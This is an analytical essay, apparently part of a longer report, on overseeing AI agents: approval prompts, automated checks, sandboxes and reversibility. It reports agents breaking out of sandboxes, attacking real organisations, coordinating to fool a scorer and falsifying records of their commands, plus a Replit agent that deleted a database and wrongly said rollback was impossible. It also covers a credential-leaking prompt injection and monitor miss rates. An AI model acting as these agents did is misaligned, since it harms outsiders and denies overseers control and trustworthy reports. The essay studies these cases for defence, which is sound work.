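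The theory behind this worry goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is small, skimping on safety affects who wins more than capability does. The teams also have an enmity e towards each other. At e = 0 they don't care who wins, and at e = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

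If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), capped at 1 (full safety). With μ = 1 and e = 1 (full enmity), two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and face a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams face an 80% chance. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces their chance of disaster to zero. At full enmity, letting two teams see each other's capabilities raises the chance from 50% to 67%, because teams that turn out to be close in capability compete harder.

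Competition erodes safety in this model, but one team's restraint doesn't necessarily backfire. Armstrong and colleagues don't work through that case, though the result can be calculated from their payoffs. If one of the two teams with a 50% chance of disaster publicly commits to full safety and its rival carries on as before, the careful team wins only one race in eight and the chance of disaster falls slightly, to 44%. But the rival now has a comfortable lead and less reason to take risks. Its best response is to raise its own safety level to about 0.82, which lowers the chance of disaster to 12%. The careful team then wins a third of the races instead of half.

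The result is less encouraging with three teams, because the two that haven't committed still race each other. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models labs that choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. In the main scenario, three labs each devote 50% to capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A rule limiting every lab to 0.06% would cut the chance to 6%. If one lab adopts that limit alone, the others cut their share to 35% and the chance falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as under the common rule.

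Gan also finds that when one lab slows slightly, its rivals speed up if the prize for winning is less than N(N − 2) times the value that each lab keeps whether or not it wins, where N is the number of labs. That multiple is 3 for three labs and 8 for four, so rivals are more likely to speed up when there are more labs. Gan took the 75% input from a forecasting group's scenario, and none of the percentages is an estimate of real risk. With a 25% input, the common rule still reduces risk, but by much less.

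Safety work can also backfire when a developer uses a safety improvement to take more risk. Robert Trager and several co-authors have studied this choice, which they call the safety-performance tradeoff. If researchers find a cheap way to make AI systems safer at every level of performance, a developer could keep its performance the same and be safer, or raise performance until the risk is back where it started. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces an interactive version of their model, explains that competition can wipe out the whole safety gain. For total risk to rise, however, the improvement has to work at all levels of performance and the winner has to be determined by one particular formula. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. When developers are already pushing performance as far as they practically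 can, safety improvements always reduce risk.

Gan roughly estimates the size of the same effect. If safety research became 25% more productive and labs kept their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because the labs respond by racing faster, it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried that left labs room to speed up, the faster race offset roughly a quarter to a third of the gain.

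The clearest cases of backfire come from Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. Their developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's safety level is

s = A × X^α × p^(−θ)

where X is the computing power it spends on safety, p is its performance, and A and α describe how productive safety spending is. The exponent θ measures the "safety tax", or how much harder it becomes to keep a system safe as its performance improves. They found two ways for a well-meant policy to go wrong:

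- Cheaper computing power for a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals often lowers overall safety, because the rivals cut corners to keep up. A subsidy large enough to put the rivals out of contention makes a disaster very unlikely.
- Dearer computing power for everyone lowers safety when θ is small, because developers cut their safety spending along with the rest. It raises safety when θ exceeds α/β, where β describes how quickly performance grows with computing power.

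Jensen and colleagues checked these patterns by computer at selected values but did not prove them in general. Their results show that a cost can backfire even when it falls equally on every developer, so a rule that applies to all of them does not guarantee safety if it only makes development more expensive.

How much risk a country takes when it is behind in a race depends largely on how hostile the rivals are. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that is behind waits until it catches up before using a risky technology, provided that the two sides are only moderately adversarial or the state that is behind isn't very capable. The model offers no such reassurance if that state is both highly hostile and capable. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified AI race were more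 likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. This supports the worry that falling behind leads to more risk-taking, although a laboratory game is very different from a decision by a government or an AI company.

All of these models are about how carefully developers build AI, so they apply only indirectly to limits on what a finished agent may do. Preventing a customer's agent from deleting accounts need not slow the developer's research, though requiring approval for actions by the developer's own research agents would. Much also depends on whether customers see a constraint as a defect. Jensen and colleagues allow for a small or even negative safety tax, as there might be for self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were safe as well as capable. If companies give more work to agents that can't ruin them,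 as Anthropic says they do with read-only access, a developer could gain an advantage over competitors by offering tighter limits.

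## How much human approval of each action prevents

An approval prompt prevents harm only if someone refuses the harmful request. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

Reviewers can approve nearly every request and still be paying attention. If one request in 200 is harmful, a reviewer who catches every harmful one and approves the rest will approve 99.5%. To tell careful approval from careless approval, someone has to plant harmful requests and count how often reviewers refuse them.

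### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic tested whether people would approve dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also tested auto mode, the automated check in Claude Code, on the same commands.

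The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the check blocked 937 (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Testers blocked | Testers approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

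Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 6 more than the check alone. If the testers had been as alert to the 116 commands the check missed as they were to the rest, they would have caught about 17 of them instead of 6. It seems that the commands the check missed also tended to look harmless to people, so adding a person helps less than you would expect from the two separate rates.

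Suppose that in real use one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes ten seconds to answer. At the testers' rate, people working without an automated check would stop one dangerous command for every 7,400 prompts, or about 20 hours of work. With the check also running, they would stop one extra command for every 175,500 prompts, or about 490 hours. Spending 20 hours to save a production database is reasonable, but 490 hours is hard to justify unless the command could do far more damage than that.

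People also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. The database agent described earlier makes about sixty tool calls, so if it proposes deleting the 3,000 accounts near the end, the manager's chance of blocking the deletion will be closer to 5% than to 17%. Asking for approval less often would probably help, but even early in a session, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands.

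The size of the decline is less certain than its direction. Each session contained only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different testers, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who click quickly. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the command's position.

### People reviewing their own work

The experiment doesn't measure how often developers stop dangerous commands on their own code. The testers had nothing of their own to lose and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved in a test environment would do real damage. A developer who could lose a week's work has more reason to read the command, and also knows which tables and servers matter.

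Other differences would make developers do worse. People usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and a developer who answers dozens or hundreds of prompts a day is much more used to clicking "approve". The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the database agent's deletion looks like what the manager asked for.

These differences would have to be very large to change the ranking. Developers would need to reject these commands about six and a half times as often as the testers did to match the check. If they rejected them three times as often, they would still approve 59%. But Anthropic commissioned the study, built the check and published the results in the announcement that made the check the default for most of its paying users, so an independent repeat would be useful. The check's 89% could easily be lower on commands that somebody else chose.

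Anthropic's auto mode lets an agent read files and edit code inside the project without review. For most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, a second model quickly decides whether to allow or block the action, then reasons at more length about any it flagged. This model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. In tests on real work inside the company, Anthropic found that an earlier version let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. At that rate, a job of sixty calls has about a one-in-five chance of at least one false block, compared with sixty interruptions if a person approves every call.

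The 17% comes from about nine actions, so the true rate could be half as high or nearly twice as high. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user might say "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) without meaning that the agent should overwrite the project's history. The 6 commands that only testers caught may understate what attentive owners would add, because a tester working on somebody else's project doesn't immediately know what the user meant, as the user would.

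Some of the 52 actions were collected because an employee had refused them, so people working on their own projects do sometimes stop an agent. Anthropic concedes that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its argument for the check concerns the typical user, who reviews less carefully.

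Attackers also look for weak points in the check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the check in response, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the stronger version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Apollo designed the attacks to make the check fail, so 7% is not an estimate of its miss rate in ordinary use. No people reviewed the same attacks, so we can't tell whether approval prompts would have done better or worse.

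### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with the check in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Severity ran from 0, for a reversible action in the user's own workspace, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7.

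Under manual approval, 6.3% of the flagged sessions contained harm rated 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% under the check. The rate was higher under manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Unlike the tester study, this comparison involves real code and real damage, but it has several weaknesses:

- Nobody assigned users to one mode or the other at random. Developers may keep manual approval on for exactly the production work where mistakes are most serious, and that would raise the 6.3% even if the prompts were helping.
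- The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the monitoring flags 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions but 300 of every 10,000 under the check. Serious harm would then occur in about six manual sessions and seven checked ones, and the advantage of the check would vanish. It disappears whenever the monitoring flags checked sessions more than 2.6 times as often.
- A user who reads a proposed deletion and knowingly approves it has agreed to it without having asked for it. If the grading model counted such cases as unrequested harm, it inflated the figure for manual approval.
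- The vendor's own model did the grading, and without the number of sessions in each group there is no way to judge how much of the gap is chance.

The comparison makes it hard to believe that manual approval prevents nearly all serious harm, because some of these actions went ahead even though people had the chance to refuse them. It is much weaker evidence that a company would halve the harm by switching to the check.

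### Approving plans and interrupting work

People pay more attention when the decision is larger. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Most rejected plans are probably not dangerous, since users also reject plans when they want something done differently. But the gap suggests that they read the plans. A manager who would approve the fifty-seventh database prompt without checking it might well object to a plan to delete every customer without a purchase since 2022, because the manager can see the rule in the plan and knows about the prepaid contracts.

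Approving a plan doesn't protect against what the agent improvises later. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, an upload to a company drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. A person reviewing the plan would not have seen that step. An automated check blocked it and prompted the user to decide what to do next. Plan approval and automated checks therefore work well together, since the person judges the aim of the work and the check screens for individual steps that go beyond it.

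Experienced users seem to move towards this kind of supervision on their own. In its February 2026 study of agent use, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

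Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy: people stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. That is plausible, but people might also interrupt more often without watching more closely. While they approve every action, they can correct the agent at the next prompt, but once they turn the prompts off, they have to interrupt it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the study, stresses that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption.

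Many interruptions also have little to do with danger. According to figures The Decoder reproduces from the study, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the study didn't measure how much. Interruptions must also come in time. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and a command that deletes a table may finish in one second. Watching an agent is therefore a reasonable way to keep an hour of work on course, but it works poorly for stopping a single irreversible action.

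People also appear to supervise agents less on harder tasks. Anthropic estimated that, among customers who build their own agents on Claude, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Anthropic used a model to make these estimates from individual tool calls, so they may omit reviews that took place elsewhere.

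### What change boards prevent

Companies were arguing about whether to require approval for software changes long before they had AI agents. Many require a change advisory board, a committee from outside the team that wrote the software, to approve changes before they go live. DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software organisations, reported in 2019 that approval by such boards or by senior managers slowed delivery. It found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with a lower rate of failed changes.

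DORA also found support for the explanation that slow approvals could make failures worse by leading teams to save up their changes and release them in larger batches, which do more damage if something in them is wrong. It recommends that colleagues review each other's changes during development, backed by automated tests. Its evidence is therefore against review by people far from the work, not against human review in general. The user who answers an agent's approval prompt is usually much closer to the work than a board is, though often in more of a hurry.

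Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* makes a stronger version of the claim, reporting that organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. But DORA counts speed as part of performance, so some of that figure just reflects the time approvals take. The paper's co-authors include the head of DORA and the chief executive of a company that sells tools for tracking software changes. Another co-author, an engineer at Deutsche Bank, cautions that the DORA survey records perceptions, and that experienced teams may rate themselves more harshly than inexperienced ones.

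In *Implementing technology change*, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom, analysed more than a million technology changes that a sample of firms made in 2019. The boards that reviewed major changes approved over 90% of them, and some boards rejected none all year. Of the major changes, 3.8% caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. Only 1.5% of emergency changes, which skip or speed up some of the usual approval steps, caused a new incident.

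The boards may still have prevented incidents. Firms send them the riskier changes, which could cause more incidents than other changes even if review helps. If the boards had cut the incident rate for major changes by more than half, from a hypothetical 8% without review, the FCA's figures would look the same. Even a board that never rejects a change may make engineers prepare more carefully. The FCA also raises another possible explanation for the low rate among emergency changes. An incident was often already open when the firm made the change, so staff may not have recorded a new one.

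DORA's survey has a similar difficulty because, as DORA itself observes, organisations often add approvals after a run of failures. If the approvals then bring the failure rate down to average, a survey will find no link between approvals and failures, even though the approvals worked. The FCA found that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents, which is weak evidence for oversight. But those firms may also have had steadier management or newer systems. A firm could separate these explanations by randomly assigning similar changes to review by the board or by colleagues, then comparing how many failed. Neither DORA nor the FCA ran such a trial.

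## What sandboxes and narrow permissions stop, and where they fail

A boundary doesn't depend on anyone's attention. It refuses a forbidden action on the sixtieth tool call just as it did on the first.

### How a boundary works

Most sandboxes combine several limits. In the customer database example, a file limit would list the folders that the agent's programs may read and those they may change. When a program tries to open a file, the operating system checks the file's location and refuses if the list doesn't allow it. The model can't persuade the operating system to allow access, because the check doesn't depend on the model's reasons for opening the file.

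A network limit does the same for connections. The sandbox either blocks all of them or sends them through a proxy, a program that checks each destination against an approved list. The company might approve only the database server and the outgoing mail server.

To keep credentials outside the sandbox, the company can store the database password in a separate program that adds it to the agent's queries on their way out. The agent can then use the database without holding the password. With Claude Cowork, Anthropic leaves the user's credentials in the computer's protected store and gives the agent a token, a temporary key with narrower rights, for each session. Cancelling the token doesn't lock out the user. A token that expires after an hour is also useless to a thief who finds it the next day.

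None of these limits prevents an unwise action that the agent has permission to take. A sandboxed agent that can delete rows from the customer table can still delete the 3,000 accounts, including those with prepaid contracts.

### Three designs and the most each can lose

In May 2026 Anthropic described how it contains three of its products. Willison (2026), a software developer, welcomed the account because it is hard to know how far to trust a sandbox without thorough documentation, which makers rarely provide.

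| | Temporary container (claude.ai) | Local sandbox (Claude Code) | Virtual machine (Claude Cowork) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent's code runs | On Anthropic's servers | On the user's computer | In a simulated computer on the user's computer |
| What the agent can do | Run code and create files during one session | Read files, change those in the project folder, and use the network only by exception | Work in folders the user has chosen and reach approved destinations |
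| What the user has to judge | Nothing | Commands that need an exception | Nothing at each step |
| The most it can lose | The contents of the container | The project folder | The chosen folders |

An agent in the temporary container can do the least damage, but also the least useful work. The container is deleted after the session, and the agent can't touch anything on the user's computer, including files the user might want help with.

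Claude Code needs a project's files, so its sandbox lets it work freely inside the project folder. A program outside the sandbox can still grant exceptions, and it may run a command without limits after a misleading instruction or a tired developer's approval. Anthropic accepts this risk partly because most Claude Code users are developers who can read the commands.

Most Cowork users can't, so Anthropic wanted a limit that nobody could waive by approving a prompt. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no component had the authority to grant an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the product stopped working. Anthropic therefore moved the part of the agent that decides what to do next out of the virtual machine. The code the agent runs stays inside, and Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal. It also moved out locally installed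 connectors, which link the agent to other software, and now relies on administrators to decide which to allow.

The bottom row of the table is a little optimistic. A connector to the company's payment system would let Cowork do damage far beyond the chosen folders. Claude Code can also read more than it can change, so a command that gains network access could disclose files the agent cannot delete.

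### What the limits achieved

With its sandbox on, Claude Code asked for permission 84% less often. The same reduction would cut the database agent's sixty prompts to about ten. People pay less attention as prompts pile up, so the manager would probably read the remaining ten more carefully. But the 84% figure measures interruptions, so we can't use it to estimate how much harm the sandbox prevented.

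An internal exercise in February 2026 is better evidence that agents need outside limits. A researcher playing the attacker tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a ready-made prompt. The prompt looked like routine work, but one step told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of Anthropic's 25 trials.

Claude usually resists planted instructions. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5–6% of cases after a hundred attempts that adapted to its responses. This resistance depends on telling the user's wishes apart from a stranger's, but in the exercise the instruction came from the user. An automated check that compares actions with the user's request would have had the same problem.

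Anthropic concludes that only outside limits could have stopped the leak, by blocking the transfer whatever its purpose and keeping the credentials out of reach. It doesn't report rerunning the test with those limits, but the reasoning is sound if the limits hold. The 96% figure comes from a single prompt, so it is not a general rate at which Claude leaks credentials.

### Failures at the openings

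A sandbox with no openings would contain an agent perfectly but make it nearly useless. Every boundary used in practice therefore lets something through, and Anthropic's most instructive failures happened at these openings.

An outside report showed that files could leave Cowork through a service on its approved list. The service was Anthropic's own, and Cowork can't work without it. The sandbox worked as intended, and the data still got out. Anthropic used to think of the list as a set of safe destinations, but it now treats each entry as permission to do everything the destination allows.

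The same problem would affect the database agent. If the company approves the mail server so that the agent can write to customers, the agent can also email the entire customer list to anyone. The company would need a narrower rule, perhaps one that limits who may receive mail or how much the agent may attach. Such rules take work to write and will sometimes block legitimate jobs, a burden that a later section measures.

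A permission check can also fail because it comes too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's files take effect before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic fixed them by making the software wait for the user's agreement.

Anthropic found that the standard parts of its sandboxes held up, while the parts it wrote itself had flaws. The virtual-machine software had survived years of attacks before anyone used it for AI agents, but Anthropic had written the network filter that let the files through. A company that builds a sandbox should probably expect its own additions to fail first.

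The stronger isolation also kept companies' security software out of Cowork, which prevented live monitoring. That software could run inside the virtual machine instead, but the agent's code might interfere with it there.

### A limit that nobody set

Three incidents that came to light in July 2026 tested boundaries much harder. All three happened during cybersecurity tests in which developers or evaluators had switched off the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, so the boundary was most of the protection that remained. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often a customer's agent breaks out. A later section considers what they imply for larger harm.

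The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. A virtual machine separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but nothing comparable limited what they did on the internet. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, all directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts and files it left behind, so the 10 runs were not independent.

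In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but concedes that harm was sometimes avoided only narrowly and through human vigilance. Its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

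The runs show that some capable agents will target outsiders when a hard task gives them a reason and nothing stops them, which supports the case for bounding agents' actions. The incident isn't evidence against network limits, because none were in place. It is also only weak evidence that the virtual machine works, since no agent tried to break out of it.

They also show how a limit can end up missing. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable with earlier models, and admits it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. A company could easily make the same mistake by giving a weak agent broad permissions and then upgrading the model without reviewing them.

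### A limit left open by mistake

In Anthropic's own incidents, a misconfiguration gave the agents internet access, whereas AISI's agents had it by design, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its past test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations across six of those runs. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

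- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real but continued.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. The package registry's own security systems removed the package.
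- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Nobody noticed the incidents as they happened. The earliest dates from April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected anything. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar objected that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

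A misconfigured limit is mainly a reason to check limits. Testers could have tried every route to the internet before the evaluation began, and Anthropic lists that kind of check among the measures that might have prevented the incidents. The incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, which looks like the kind of random lapse that only slightly reduces a limit's value.

That rate understates the lapse, because other safeguards relied on the missing limit. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, so Claude mostly assumed the real companies were part of the simulation. The testers also believed Claude had no access, so they had little reason to watch the logs during the runs. Anthropic has argued that a tight boundary lets people relax their oversight, but relaxing it is safe only if someone has confirmed that the boundary works.

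Anthropic at first considered the incidents more an operational failure than a training failure. In a later assessment, it acknowledged that its checks before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. Mythos 5, for example, had correctly reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, then convinced itself that the internet wasn't real. If testing can miss such behaviour, developers have to rely more on limits outside the model. Anthropic has since tightened its containment and monitoring, and according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, it is moving 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

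### A limit that agents broke

OpenAI's incident is the hardest of the three for supporters of bounds, because its agents got past a limit that was in place. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, in sandboxes with no direct internet access. They could get software only through an internal package service, a commercial product that OpenAI ran itself. OpenAI reports that on 8 July its agents began using a flaw in this service to reach the internet.

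Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its production workers, gained the equivalent of administrator access to one computing cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to the tests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models or datasets.

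METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on a visit to OpenAI by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service. About 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's analysis as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

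The package service in this incident wasn't designed to keep its users apart, so agents could leave each other messages using only the permissions they needed to install software. They had to exploit a flaw to reach the internet from there. As with Cowork, the weak point was a service that the boundary had to let through, but this one was a commercial product rather than something the developer had written.

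The number of agents made the boundary's task much harder. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them. Suppose each has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. If 10,000 work separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

With 30,000 agents, the chance that at least one gets past the boundary rises to 95%, and if they can share what they find, the rest can follow. A boundary that would almost certainly hold against one agent may therefore be unreliable against a large group.

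The agents also pushed hardest where honest work had failed. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. In some of AISI's runs, too, a faulty prompt led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. These incidents suggest that q, the share of severe cases in which a cap fails, rises when a persistent agent has no legitimate way to finish.

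OpenAI concludes that each security goal needs several independent controls. If two barriers each fail against one attacker in ten and the failures are independent, only one attacker in a hundred gets past both. But if whatever defeats the first barrier also defeats the second, one in ten still gets past both. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that had broken out of its sandbox and tried to reach the internet directly, but the agent then got around them through the package service.

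### Warnings that didn't stop the attack

OpenAI could have stopped its agents earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and getting unauthorized internet access. An alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over the package service. They rebuilt it with tighter rules, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

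Hugging Face detected the attack first, through its own automated monitoring, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after a further alert about activity on its systems. By then the attack had been over for a week. The agents had gone from a single Hugging Face worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours, so a response that took days was far too slow to stop them.

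OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and expects them to pause the work if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. It claims its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but earlier alerts also reached staff and the tests continued, so the rule about pausing is probably the more important change.

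Agents also tried to falsify records of their actions. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had run a different command from the one it appeared to run. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These accounts are hard to reconcile, unless OpenAI means only that the logs accurately recorded the commands as they appeared. Either way, monitoring that relies on an agent's own transcript is less secure than monitoring from outside the sandbox.

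The safeguards that OpenAI had left off might have helped a lot. In its preliminary experiments, the software and instructions it uses for its public coding agent cut the tendency to attack systems outside the task by more than 99%. If each agent's chance of getting out fell by as much, the 63% in the example above would fall to about 1%. Ordinary deployments may therefore be much safer than these tests, as long as the safeguards work as well against agents stuck on impossible tasks in other settings.

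### Why contained failures stay out of the record

When a boundary works, there is usually no victim to notify or damage to explain, so few people hear about it. OpenAI's report mentions several attempts blocked by its own controls or Hugging Face's, but only because other attempts succeeded. If the network controls had held on 9 July, the public might never have learned that an agent had escaped its sandbox.

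Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. Schneier asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. A company that reports a near miss may invite similar questions. METR acknowledges that a critical report could discourage developers from inviting outside investigators back, and that this concern influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. It has since called for independent investigations into why agents misbehave. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so an attempt that a sandbox stopped is unlikely to get one.

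This silence distorts the evidence. Suppose agents make 1,000 serious attempts to get past boundaries and succeed in 10. If companies publish one in a hundred blocked attempts and half of the successful ones, the public will hear of about ten blocked attempts and five escapes. The boundaries will seem to fail a third of the time, even though they fail 1% of the time.

Undetected escapes, on the other hand, make containment look more reliable than it is. Anthropic's escapes went unnoticed for up to three months, and AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour. A fair estimate of how often containment works would need a count of all serious attempts, blocked or successful, from developers who looked for both. Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs comes closest, but Anthropic was looking for runs in which Claude had reached the internet, so the review can't show how many attempts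 were blocked.

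## Which agent actions can be undone

When an agent makes a mistake that its boundary allows, the company may still be able to correct it. If the database agent deletes rows it should have kept, an administrator with a backup can restore them. If it orders 5,000 printed letters instead of 500, the company can cancel the order and pay the supplier's fee. This compensates for the mistake but doesn't fully reverse it, because the company loses the fee. If the agent emails the customer list to a stranger, the company can neither undo the disclosure nor compensate for it. It could make a leaked password useless by changing it, but it can't change its customers' names or purchase histories.

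### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a company that lets people build software by describing it, deleted the live database of an application that the investor Jason Lemkin was building. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing. He reported that the agent then told him Replit's rollback feature couldn't recover the data, but that the rollback worked when he tried it.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed the deletion in a post on X and called it unacceptable. By his account, Replit had backups, and a user could restore a whole project with one click. He also promised Lemkin a refund and said Replit was separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on new code could no longer reach real data.

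The refund compensated Lemkin for his trouble, and the separation guards against another deletion. But the backup helped only because Lemkin ignored what the agent told him. A user who trusted the agent might have spent days rebuilding the records by hand. Before an agent acts, the people who run a system should therefore establish which actions they can reverse, rather than ask the agent after a mistake.

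### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi propose a standard that sorts tool calls into five classes by what follows if the call succeeds as requested. Class R1 requires all three of their conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, authority to write it back without help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example from the customer database | Suggested policy |
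|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Searches for customers with no purchase since 2022 | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved state | Corrects an address after saving the old one, before anyone outside uses the new one | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step at a limited cost | Orders envelopes that the supplier lets it cancel for $10 | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
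| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Removes a colleague's access to the database | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can restore or make up for it | Emails 500 customers | Never act alone |

The class depends on the circumstances as well as the action. Deleting the 3,000 accounts is R1 if the agent has saved the rows and is allowed to write them back, R3 if only an administrator can restore the backup, and R4 if no copy exists.

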